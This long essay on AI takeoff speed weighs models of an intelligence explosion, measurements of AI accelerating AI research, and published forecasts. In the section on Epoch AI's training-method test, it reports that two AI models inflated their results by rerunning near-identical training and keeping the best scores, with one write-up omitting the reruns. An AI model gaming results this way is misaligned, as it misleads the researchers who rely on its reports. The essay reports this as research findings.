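The estimates disagree partly because the data are poor. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) consider an explosion hard to rule out but stress that their measures of both research inputs and outputs are very imperfect. All of these figures also come from a period when people did most of the research. A forecaster who uses them for an AI workforce thousands of times larger assumes that λ and β will stay the same.

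### Whether thought can replace experiments

AI research needs thought, and it needs computing power to run experiments. Better software can multiply the number of AI researchers without adding any chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use the elasticity of substitution to measure how far extra thought can make up for scarce computing power. A value above 1 means researchers can replace one input with the other fairly easily, for example by designing experiments more carefully. A value below 1 means a shortage of either input eventually holds up the work.

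The next table shows how much total research effort rises when the amount of thought increases and computing power stays fixed, with the two inputs weighted equally.

| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the thought | 1,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 times the effort | 266 times | No limit |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 32 times | No limit |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |

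If the elasticity is above 1, an explosion still requires λ to exceed β. If it is exactly 1, λ multiplied by the weight of thought in research must exceed β. In the example where λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, a weight of one half gives 0.35, which is below β, so the explosion dies out. If the elasticity is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, so growth can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find. Whitfill and Wu find that condition fairly implausible, because under it a fixed group of human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI.

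One estimate of the elasticity of substitution between computing power and thought uses data on staff, wages, chip prices and computing power at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee. This suggests that computing power can replace thought, with an estimated elasticity of 2.58.

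But the largest models also grew enormously over those years. If researchers have to test ideas on models of nearly that size, the price of a useful experiment rose faster than wages. Repeating the calculation with such experiments in place of raw computing power gives an elasticity of −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that more thought adds nothing without more experiments.

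The choice between 2.58 and roughly zero depends on whether small experiments can show what will work in large models. Whitfill and Wu's data cannot settle this, because they had only 27 yearly observations and assumed that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. Their estimates would still hold if the true ratio was different but constant, but the near-zero estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed over time. AI that is better than people at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones would also ease the computing bottleneck.

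Limited computing power could prevent an explosion but still allow a large speed-up. With an elasticity of 0.5, research effort can grow at most by a factor of one divided by the weight of computing power. That limit is twofold when the weight is one half and tenfold when it is one tenth. Ord warns that even a constant tenfold speed-up could be dangerous, because it would bring a decade of progress every year without changing the shape of the curve. A takeoff that would have lasted five years at the human pace would then last six months.

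### Putting a huge AI workforce to work

Jones's model also assumes that doubling the workforce always speeds up research by the same proportion, however large the workforce is. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) thinks this is implausible. He imagines trying to double the productivity of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could do this in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them, test them and then start again. Better tools, such as an accurate simulator of the production line, would let more of them work at once.

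AI research has similar limits. Some steps in a training run have to wait for earlier steps, and a million AI researchers are useful only if they can avoid repeating each other's work and combine their results. AI workers may be easier to coordinate than people because they can start with the same knowledge and share records instantly. Trammell expects this to cause a large one-time gain but not to remove the limit. What happens next depends on how quickly the tools for dividing up research improve:

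- If they improve at least as fast as the AI workforce grows, the usual model still holds.
- If they improve faster than the technology as a whole but more slowly than the workforce grows, an explosion still happens, but it takes longer.
- If they improve only fast enough for steady growth, AI raises the growth rate once and progress then continues at the new rate.

This weakens the argument that past growth points to an explosion. A ratio above 1 is no longer enough to show that an explosion would happen, though a ratio below 1 is still evidence against it. Researchers have barely studied how quickly these tools improve, so a forecaster has little reason to put most of her probability on any one of the three cases.

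Jones's model also treats quality and quantity as interchangeable. It implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli rejects this and separates AI's capability, the share of research tasks it can do at all, from its efficiency, the amount of work it does on those tasks per unit of computing power. He finds that an explosion requires both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people slow the rest. If only capability improves, AI takes on more tasks with the same chips, so the workforce does not grow.

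Each condition requires a return above 1. His central estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, but the range for each extends well below 1. He then drew 200,000 random combinations of the uncertain inputs. The capability condition held in 85 per cent of them and the efficiency condition in 56 per cent. Both held in 49 per cent, slightly more than the 48 per cent expected if they were independent, because slow growth in research inputs raises both returns.

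Tadepalli's 49 per cent depends on the ranges he chose for the inputs, and he says it is not the probability of an explosion. His model also leaves out the possibility that experiments or training runs will need more computing power than developers have, so a forecaster who starts from his figure can lower it for that bottleneck without counting the same evidence twice.

### A condition that allows for partial automation

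Cunningham and colleagues derive a condition that also applies when people still do part of the research. They use elasticities, which give the percentage change in an output caused by a 1 per cent change in an input. Suppose AI's algorithms become 1 per cent more efficient. The rate of further improvement changes in two ways:

- The existing advances make new ones easier or harder to find. In Jones's model, the elasticity for this direct effect is 1 − β.
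- More efficient algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds improvements faster. Multiplying the elasticities of these two steps gives the strength of what Cunningham and colleagues call the core feedback loop.

Progress accelerates without any increase in human researchers or computing power if:

direct effect + core feedback loop > 1

The threshold is 1 because the growth rate is the yearly improvement divided by current efficiency. If efficiency rises by 1 per cent and the yearly improvement rises by 1.2 per cent, the growth rate rises by about 0.2 per cent. If the yearly improvement rises by only 0.85 per cent, the improvements still get larger but the growth rate falls.

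With the earlier β of 0.5, the direct effect is 0.5. If AI does all the research, a 1 per cent gain in efficiency adds 1 per cent to research effort, and a λ of 0.7 makes the core loop 0.7. The total is 1.2, which equals the returns exponent. If people still do much of the work, a 1 per cent gain in efficiency might raise AI's capability by 2 per cent, but each 1 per cent of capability might add only 0.25 per cent to research effort. Research effort then rises by 0.5 per cent, which makes the core loop 0.35. The total is 0.85, which is below 1, so progress slows down.

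Subtracting the direct effect from both sides and dividing by 1 minus the direct effect puts the condition in a form that is easier to measure:

return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

The return to research is the same λ/β that Eth and Davidson estimate. In the example it is 1.4, and the condition fails because 1.4 × 0.25 × 2 is only 0.7. The loop can therefore be too weak today even if λ/β is above 1. Cunningham and colleagues judge from rough figures for 2026 that the loop is too weak, although they think it is getting stronger.

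The elasticities can also fall after an acceleration begins. This can happen if AI learns to improve only part of the training process, which creates a bottleneck of the kind Thorstad describes. Some algorithms also have little room to improve. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed. Either limit could produce what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt, which ends unless AI starts to improve the limiting part.

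### Acceleration in narrow skills

An AI could get much better at improving algorithms without getting much better at anything else. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow skills, which help improve algorithms, from broad skills, which affect economic output. Their condition for algorithmic progress to keep accelerating depends only on narrow skills, so it could be met while the wider economy changes little.

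Broad skills will accelerate as well only if efficiency gains keep improving them. Those improvements might stop if broad skills depend on data that is hard to collect. For example, an AI can quickly check whether a new algorithm runs faster or a proof is correct, but it takes much longer to learn whether a business plan was good. Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term and expect it to appear mainly in software, games, mathematics and similar fields.

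An intelligence explosion, as many models define it, could happen without a hard takeoff. Algorithms could become 1,000 times more efficient within months while AI remained worse than people at much of the work people do. But a narrow acceleration could become broad. An AI trying only to do well on benchmarks could discover how to learn from far fewer examples, which would help it with almost everything. If a forecaster put the chance of a narrow acceleration at 40 per cent, and the chance that it would then quickly become broad at 50 per cent, this route would add at most 20 percentage points to the probability of a hard takeoff.

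Feedback can also run through the economy, as better AI earns money that buys more chips and data, which improve AI further. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) finds that growth becomes explosive if this loop and the loops between fields of research together overcome diminishing returns. Bottlenecks do not prevent this if automation spreads quickly enough. Scarce computing power is therefore a stronger objection to a sudden explosion than to an eventual one, because an explosion that has to wait for new chip factories is more likely to be soft.

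### Ord's result about generation time

All the equations so far assume that AI improves continuously. In practice each round of improvement takes time, because developers have to design, train and test a new system before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. He compares the process to feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, the sound gets louder in steps of about a tenth of a second, the time it takes to cross the gap. With AI, a step could last months or years.

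Suppose every round of improvement takes six months and squares AI's level, which rises from 2 to 4, 16, 256 and then 65,536 within two years. The level is still finite at every date, because only a finite number of rounds fit before it and each adds a finite amount, whereas the continuous version of such growth reaches infinity at a definite date. The level also stays finite if the rounds get shorter but always last at least some minimum time, even a second.

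Growth can reach infinity in finite time only if infinitely many rounds fit into a finite period. This requires the generation time to shrink towards zero fast enough. If successive rounds last 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total time grows without limit, although it takes more than 12,000 rounds to fill ten years. If they last 1 year, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, all of them together take less than 20 months.

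Ord proves that growth reaches infinity in finite time if and only if two conditions hold:

1. The generation times add up to a finite total.
2. The gains from all the rounds add up to an infinite total.

Both conditions must hold. Even enormous gains in each round do not lead to infinity in finite time if the rounds shorten too slowly, but a fixed gain is sufficient if they shorten fast enough.

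The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff described a simple example in 1985. Suppose AI does the research that makes computers faster, and the first doubling of computer speed takes two years. The AI researchers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on:

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

By the end of the fourth year, computers would be infinitely fast. Ord doubts that anything like this could happen, because each new generation of chips takes some minimum time to make and physics limits how fast chips can get. He thinks the same holds for other loops. Developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades, and designing a better training method could take months. An AI can rewrite the software around itself in seconds, but that alone would soon stop helping.

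A minimum generation time rules out infinite speed but slows takeoff only a little. Suppose no doubling in Solomonoff's series can take less than a month. The first five doublings still take 46.5 months, and each later one takes a month, so computers become 1,000 times faster after 51.5 months instead of 48. From then on, they become about 4,000 times faster every year until they reach some other limit.

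Ord finds it quite plausible that AI will first improve at a steady human pace, and then faster as AI shortens the rounds of improvement. When the rounds cannot get much shorter, growth would settle at a much higher steady rate, and finally it would level off. The ceiling might come from the chips, the algorithms or the training data, and it might be well below the highest possible intelligence. A forecaster can accept his theorem and still expect a hard takeoff, because AI might go far beyond human ability before reaching any of these limits.

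### What local measurements can't settle

In the basic equation, the exponent never changes, so measuring it once would be enough to predict all future growth. Ord shows that if the exponent can change, we can't determine from measurements over a limited period whether growth will reach infinity, because weak growth can be followed by much stronger growth, or the reverse.

He gives the example of a measure of AI that grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the one after. If the growth rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, the measure rises about 300-fold within a year but never becomes infinite. Someone who knows only the basic equation, however, would conclude from the first three months that r is above 1 and that the measure will become infinite.

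Two equations can also give similar results for a long time even if only one of them reaches infinity in finite time. Suppose the rate of improvement is A^1.5 in the first and A × log(A) in the second, where the growth rate rises by the same amount with each doubling of A. If A starts at 1 in the first and about 2.7 in the second, both begin with a growth rate of 1 per year. The first reaches 1,000 times its starting level after 1.94 years and infinity after two years. The second reaches 1,000 times its starting level after 2.07 years and never becomes infinite. The two would be hard to tell apart using noisy data from the first year.

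Ord still counts a measured elasticity above 1 as some evidence for an explosion, and one below 1 as some evidence against it. He also recommends tracking how the elasticity is changing and how far developers can shorten each round. He suggests that governments might require companies to report their generation times.

Whether growth is faster than exponential can also depend on how researchers measure it. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo, the standard rating of players, but exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent, because Elo is based on the logarithm of those odds. The choice between a quantity and its logarithm doesn't affect whether growth reaches infinity, because both become infinite at the same time.

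Some measures can reach infinity without anything extraordinary happening. For example, an AI's average time between mistakes on a set of tasks becomes infinite when it stops making mistakes on them, but it might still be worse than people at other tasks.

### A prior over r and a prior over equations

This affects how a forecaster should choose a prior. Spreading credence evenly over values of r from 0 to 2, as in the earlier example based on Li and colleagues' model, assigns 50 per cent probability to growth that slows down and 50 per cent to growth that reaches infinity. Steady exponential growth gets zero probability because it requires r to be exactly 1. Growth that keeps accelerating without reaching infinity also gets zero because no value of r produces it.

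Ord objects that the assumed form of the equation does most of the work here. If the forecaster is also unsure which equation is right, she can give some credence to A × log(A). This form could arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each one becomes slightly more productive as their number grows. She can also give credence to an equation in which every round takes at least some minimum time. Suppose she divides her credence as follows, and again spreads r evenly from 0 to 2 wherever it appears:

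| Equation | Credence | Growth slows down | Accelerates but never reaches infinity | Reaches infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous, with A^r | 50% | 25% | 0% | 25% |
| Rounds of a minimum length, with A^r | 40% | 20% | 20% | 0% |
| Continuous, with A × log(A) | 10% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Total | 100% | 45% | 30% | 25% |

The probability of infinity falls from 50 to 25 per cent, though she has learned nothing new about AI. The weights are as arbitrary as the choice of alternatives in any ignorance prior. But the wider prior has a clear advantage, because Bayes' rule can never raise a credence of zero. A forecaster who considers only values of r gives Ord's middle course zero probability, and no amount of evidence could change that.

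The change matters much less for hard takeoff. In the example based on Li and colleagues' model, the chance of reaching infinity within a year was 23 per cent. If the forecaster gives the continuous equation only half of her credence, this chance falls to about 12 per cent. But the other equations can also take AI far beyond human ability within a year, so the probability of a hard takeoff need not fall by half. To find that probability, she has to calculate how long each equation takes to get from human ability to a stated higher level, then average the results, weighting them by her credence in each equation.

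## What measurements and experiments on AI research show

A forecaster can narrow the choice of equations by finding out how much AI already speeds up AI research. Cunningham and colleagues use the available data to evaluate their condition for progress to keep accelerating without more researchers or computing power. They measure AI's ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that the research group Epoch AI calculates from the results of many standard tests.

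### The 15 per cent threshold

The condition multiplies three numbers, and the product has to exceed 1:

1. The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both triple each year, so the return is ln 3 / ln 3, or 1.
2. The response of capability to efficiency is about 6.5. This comes from the way the index rises with the computing power used in training, where each doubling adds about 4.5 points. They assume that doubling the efficiency of the algorithms does the same.
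3. The response of research effort to capability is the proportional gain in effort from one more point on the index. They have almost no direct evidence about this number, so they work out how large it would have to be.

1 × 6.5 × response > 1, so response > 1 / 6.5 ≈ 0.15

One more point on the index therefore has to raise research productivity by at least 15 per cent. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released in May 2026, scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 together with the coding agent Claude Code. Studies from that time did not clearly show that AI made engineers any faster. In April 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them four times as productive. If all of that gain came from the 16 points, each point was worth:

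4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09

That is 9 per cent per point, well below the 15 per cent threshold. Passing the threshold over the same 16 points would have required a speed-up of more than ninefold.

Both figures are fragile, as the following variations show. Each one changes a single input.

| Assumption | Gain per point | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 9% | 15% |
| Staff became twice as productive, not four times | 4% | 15% |
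| Staff are only a third of research effort | 3% | 15% |
| The whole fourfold gain came in the last 8 points | 19% | 15% |
| Algorithms become ten times as efficient each year | 9% | 7% |
| Research effort grows sixfold each year | 9% | 25% |

The fourfold speed-up is the weakest input. Cunningham and colleagues themselves think it is very likely too high, and it describes only people's work, while research also needs computing power. They cite an estimate that researchers' pay is about a third of the cost of developing a model. If labour has that weight, a fourfold gain in labour raises total research effort only 1.6 times.

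The 9 per cent is also an average over 15 months, but the value of the next point is what matters. Cunningham and colleagues think each point has been worth more than the last. In the extreme case where the first eight points gave nothing, the feedback loop would already be strong enough.

The return to research is nearly as uncertain. The assumption that efficiency triples each year comes from a 2024 study of the first stage of training. A 2026 estimate covering the whole development process is tenfold a year, and with that figure the published 9 per cent passes the test. Faster growth in research effort would lower the estimated return, because the same progress would have taken more work.

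The calibration also has two smaller problems. The fourfold report is about Claude Mythos Preview, but the 16 points come from a different model. Epoch AI gives each score a margin of error of about two points, so nobody can reliably measure the effect of a single point by comparing two successive models. The calibration is therefore weak evidence that the loop was still below the threshold in mid-2026, and it can't show how far below.

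### What researchers report

In November 2025, a few months before Anthropic's fourfold figure, heavy users of AI at the company reported lower speed-ups with Claude Opus 4.5. The median was 2x and the mean was above 3x, as wunan noted on LessWrong.

METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR worded the question. Speed can rise more than value because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. A researcher might build an interactive dashboard that would have taken days by hand but adds little to the project. On one of the value questions, respondents put their gain at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times for March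 2027.

Company records show larger changes. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 article by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, published by Anthropic, which reports that the average engineer there merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The article also reports that Claude models from 2025 made better research decisions than human researchers half of the time, and that Mythos Preview did so 64 per cent of the time in April 2026. The comparison of research decisions is more relevant to takeoff, because faster coding doesn't replace the work of choosing what to try next.

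In July 2026 OpenAI announced that the share of its research computing power used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months, which means it must have started at 1 per cent or less. In the announcement, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Better Call Sol The Workhorse*, OpenAI added that such figures don't measure research progress on their own. The increase shows how quickly OpenAI's researchers took up AI agents, but it is only weak evidence of what they gained from using them.

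To get from faster coding to faster research, METR (2026) used this formula in July:

whole-researcher speed-up = [β × g^(σ − 1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ − 1))

Here β is the share of time spent on coding before AI, g is the speed-up in coding, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between coding and other work. Suppose coding took half of a researcher's time and AI makes it four times as fast. The researcher becomes 1.6 times as productive if extra code cannot replace other work at all (σ = 0), and 2.5 times as productive if it can do so fairly easily (σ = 2).

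### Why self-reports run high

People who use AI for their work don't see how long the same work would have taken without it. In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers and found that AI slowed them down, although they believed it had made them faster. On average, they overestimated its effect on their working time by 40 percentage points.

A fourfold speed-up cuts the time a task takes by 75 per cent. If Anthropic's staff overestimated their savings by as much as those developers did, the true saving would be 35 per cent and the speed-up about 1.5-fold, or less than 3 per cent per point on the index. This is only an illustration, because AI and people's experience with it have changed a great deal since early 2025.

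People still seem to exaggerate their gains from AI. Seven respondents to METR's 2026 survey claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could examine public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own employees reported lower gains than any other group. They may have learned caution from the 2025 trial, or they may be overcorrecting.

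METR (2026) reported in February that developers in a later trial were holding back tasks they might have to do without AI. One compared working without it to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. The missing tasks were probably those where AI helps most, so a trial of this kind may understate the gain from AI.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids this problem by giving every participant AI. In a pilot published on 30 November, METR randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Each participant had eight hours of their own working time to make a training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

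This is close to the evidence that Cunningham and colleagues had asked for, because it compares two levels of AI ability directly. Fable 5 scores 7.5 points more than Opus 4.6 on Epoch AI's index, so each point was worth:

1.8^(1/7.5) ≈ 1.08

The result, 8 per cent, is close to the earlier 9 per cent and doesn't rely on anyone's impression of their own speed. But given the index's margins of error, the true gap could plausibly be 4 points, which would make each point worth 16 per cent, or 11 points, which would make each worth 5 per cent. The pilot also used a single task with an easily measured result. AI is usually at its best on such tasks, so the gain across all of AI research is probably smaller.

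### Faster progress at Anthropic

Researchers can also measure whether AI itself is improving faster. Anthropic gave METR extensive access to internal information for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's AI was improving about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop a further acceleration.

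METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from this in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was making progress about 1.7 times as fast. This is much less than the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in April. We would expect such a gap if self-reports run high and faster staff still have to wait for experiments.

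Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help competitors. METR also says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its staff and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it.

The assessment doesn't contradict the calibration, because Anthropic was also adding people and chips, and because AI can make research 1.7 times as fast even if each further improvement adds too little to sustain the acceleration by itself. But the assessment makes a very weak feedback loop less likely. If METR is right, AI's contribution grew from too small to measure to a large part of all progress in under two years.

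### Can AI invent a training method?

Measuring how much AI speeds up human researchers can't show what would happen if AI worked alone. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test that Epoch AI built to find out. Epoch AI chose a recent paper by human researchers on Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a training method in which an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. It then asked two models that had never seen the paper, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5, to each invent a method that beat a strong existing one. Each model had 3,000 hours of graphics processor time and no internet access.

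On a generous reading, Sol's method produced 35 per cent of the human method's gain. It also made training much slower, and when Owen and Bye adjusted for that, the figure fell to 15 per cent. Even this smaller gain seems to have come from older methods that Sol copied. Fable 5's method produced no improvement.

Fable 5 and Sol both made their results look better than they were by repeating almost identical training runs and keeping the best scores, so a lucky run could be mistaken for an improvement. Fable 5's notes describe the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Sol's write-up left the reruns out. Researchers who have to check every result for this lose some of the time that AI saves them.

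Coming up with ideas was only part of the difficulty. The paper was probably in the training data of two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, yet neither matched its result. Astra came closest by partly rebuilding the human method without attribution. Fable 5.1 tried to build the method but stopped after several failed experiments.

The test used a single paper, which was a demanding choice because Epoch AI picked a human method that had worked. Most ideas that human researchers try do not work, so a good researcher with the same 3,000 hours might well have failed too. The result is strong evidence that these models could not reliably replace a research team, but it is little help in estimating how far they were behind a typical researcher. Owen and Bye add that recent models do far better than models from a year earlier would have.

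### Can AI answer an open research question?

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI a less clearly defined job. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 the main questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, and the other was about detecting when the data in a table no longer resembles a model's training data. Claude had six days, $3,000 of credit for running AI models and further credit for experiments. The researchers who had spent months on each question then graded Claude's paper on it.

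They chose this method because ordinary peer review is a poor test. When two NeurIPS committees judged the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of them, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A company can also submit many AI-written papers and mention only those accepted.

The graders rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. One grader called the experiments bizarre. The other objected that after trying a few signals without success, the AI had concluded that no useful one existed.

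The engineering went much better. The AI reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, and people had to fix only one software fault. Before the test, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this expected the AI to get stuck in errors it couldn't resolve.

The AI's main weakness was its judgement about what to pursue. In the persona project, it planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. It dropped its most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests and spent less than half its credit on either project. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the human graders later found, but the AI responded mostly by adding caveats instead of changing direction. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced nearly all the same failures.

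Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Two of the principal researchers wrote *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* for AI as Normal Technology, and acknowledge that they are known for a particular position in the debate on self-improvement. But the papers were poor enough that these biases probably didn't decide the result.

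### How much of AI research can a computer check?

AI does far better when a computer can score the result. Build Fast with AI (2026) reports an experiment by the company Prime Intellect in which AI tried to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Fable 5 worked for up to eight days and closed 82 per cent of the gap between the starting point and a record that dozens of people had reached over months of work. In November, METR (2026) judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 was substantially better than Fable 5.1 at such tasks, but unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

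The newest results on work that needs judgement are still poor. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and its staff found none of the tests useful. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two with the highest scores on its index.

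The implications for takeoff depend on how much AI progress comes from work that a computer can check. Developing training methods that use less computing power is largely work of this kind. *AI as Normal Technology* predicts that it will bring rapid gains in efficiency, but not an intelligence explosion. If judgement is essential to AI progress, it could become the kind of bottleneck that Thorstad expects.

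The weakness could also disappear quickly. Kirgis and colleagues point out that if AI reviewers can reliably tell good research from bad, developers can use their verdicts to train better AI researchers. The two projects don't show whether AI reviewers are that reliable, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as accurate. If this training works, then within a few generations of models AI could go from needing people for every important decision to hardly needing them.

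### Has progress been continuous?

Epoch AI finds that the highest score on its index has risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024. That month OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Models without this ability had been improving by 6 points a year, so the change more than doubled the pace of progress.

Reasoning also brought a small jump. In December 2024 OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored 142.7, while the best new model without reasoning scored 135.2. At 6 points a year, the 7.5-point difference equals about 15 months of progress. AI Impacts counted only jumps equal to at least ten years of progress, so its list would not have included this one, even though it came from the most important change in AI methods of the period.

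The same scores allow a rough check on METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has doubled. Between October 2025 and June 2026, the record rose by 12.2 points, or 18 a year. Before that, it rose by 13 points a year if we start from the first reasoning model in September 2024, but by only 9.5 if we start from o1 three months later. The pace thus increased by a factor of 1.4 or 1.9. Because the latest scores have margins of error of around three points, they are consistent with both a constant pace and a recent acceleration.

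METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is how long people take to do tasks that a model completes about half the time. It has doubled roughly every four months. The measure has become much less precise because, as METR (2026) explained in February, most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. In June METR (2026) found that the result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR treated certain runs. According to R&D World, leaving those runs out gave an estimate of 71 hours, with a range from 13 to 11,400 hours. That range covers nearly ten doublings, or more than three years of progress at the usual rate. METR did not consider any of its figures robust.

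METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks. In their November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that the abilities AI research needs are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America, some abilities were still improving exponentially.

The same progress can look linear on one measure and exponential on another, as with chess ratings. Cunningham and colleagues, for example, define capability as the exponential of Epoch AI's index, so a gain of 14 points a year becomes 1.2 million-fold annual growth in capability. Ord cautions that researchers don't agree on what intelligence is, so it is unclear which quantity a model of an intelligence explosion should follow. A time horizon, like the average time between mistakes, could even become infinite without an intelligence explosion.

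The shape of these curves therefore can't show whether AI's underlying ability is accelerating. But a jump equal to many years of progress would be visible on almost any scale, and neither measure shows one. Both measures cover only models that companies have released or allowed others to test, so a jump inside a company could go unnoticed for some months.

### How far the findings move the odds

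The likelihood ratios below rest on rough judgements of how probable each finding was. A ratio above 1 favours soft takeoff.

| Finding | Probability if soft | Probability if hard | Ratio, soft to hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| The feedback loop still looks too weak in mid-2026 | 75% | 60% | 1.25 |
| AI makes progress at Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast | 30% | 50% | 0.6 |
| AI can do the engineering but not open-ended research | 60% | 50% | 1.2 |
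| No jump of several years by late 2026 | 95% | 75% | 1.3 |

The first ratio is small because a loop that later becomes explosive can be weak while people still do much of the work. Uncertainty in the calibration's inputs brings the ratio closer to 1.

The speed-up at Anthropic is the only finding here that favours hard takeoff. The introductory example of Bayes' rule assigned a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of hard takeoff to a report that AI had doubled the speed of research. The actual evidence deserves a lower ratio, about 1.7, because Christiano's gradual view also predicts that AI will speed up research well before it can do all of it, and because most of METR's evidence is secret.

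AI's failures at open-ended research fit a soft takeoff slightly better, since they suggest that some bottlenecks will take time to remove. But someone who expects a hard takeoff once AI crosses a threshold of generality would predict much the same pattern, with AI excellent at most parts of research and held back by the last one.

The absence of a jump overlaps as evidence with the smooth curves of language models, which earlier gave a ratio of 1.4 against a missing insight, so a forecaster should use only one of the two. The ratio here is slightly lower because some hard takeoffs need no missing insight and would start from a smooth curve.

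Multiplying all four ratios gives about 1.2 in favour of soft takeoff, which would lower a 30 per cent credence in hard takeoff to about 27 per cent. But the first and third findings partly overlap, because poor judgement is one reason the loop is weak. Without the third, the product is just under 1 and the credence stays at about 30 per cent.

Future measurements could have a larger effect. For example, METR might repeat its randomised comparison on open-ended research and find a gain of 20 per cent per point on the index. If the chance of that result is 15 per cent when a soft takeoff is coming and 45 per cent when a hard one is, seeing it would triple the odds of a hard takeoff and raise the same forecaster's probability of one from 30 to 56 per cent.

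## The probabilities forecasters have published

In 2018 Christiano published a credence of 30 per cent in a fast takeoff, the same figure as in that last example. By his test, a takeoff is fast if world output doubles in one year before it has doubled in four. He then discussed the question online with Kokotajlo, who gave 70 per cent to a fast takeoff in the ordinary sense and about 85 per cent to one by Christiano's test. Christiano later moved to between 40 and 50 per cent.

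Kokotajlo gave the higher figure because of an argument from Rob Bensinger of MIRI that a slow takeoff, by Christiano's test, needs a lot to go right. Output has to double within a year at some point, AI that can transform the economy has to exist years before superintelligence does, companies have to use it on a huge scale, and regulators have to let them. But if AI destroys humanity before output has doubled in any year, the takeoff is neither slow nor fast by Christiano's test. Kokotajlo's 85 per cent presumably includes such futures, so it isn't exactly comparable with Christiano's 30 per cent.

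The two also disagreed less than their figures suggest. Kokotajlo argued that if powerful AI came within ten years, takeoff would almost have to be fast, because the world economy would hardly have time to double in four years first. Christiano partly agreed, and in that case expected takeoff to last perhaps a year, and very likely more than two months. He gave a lot of weight to later arrival when he estimated 30 per cent, so someone who expects powerful AI by the early 2030s would need to adjust that figure.

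### Davidson's compute-centric model

Davidson's 2023 model is the clearest example of how to calculate the duration of a takeoff, although its inputs are now out of date. It measures progress in effective compute, the computing power used to train an AI multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If developers use ten times as much computing power and the algorithms need half as much for the same result, effective compute rises 20-fold.

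The calculation has three main inputs:

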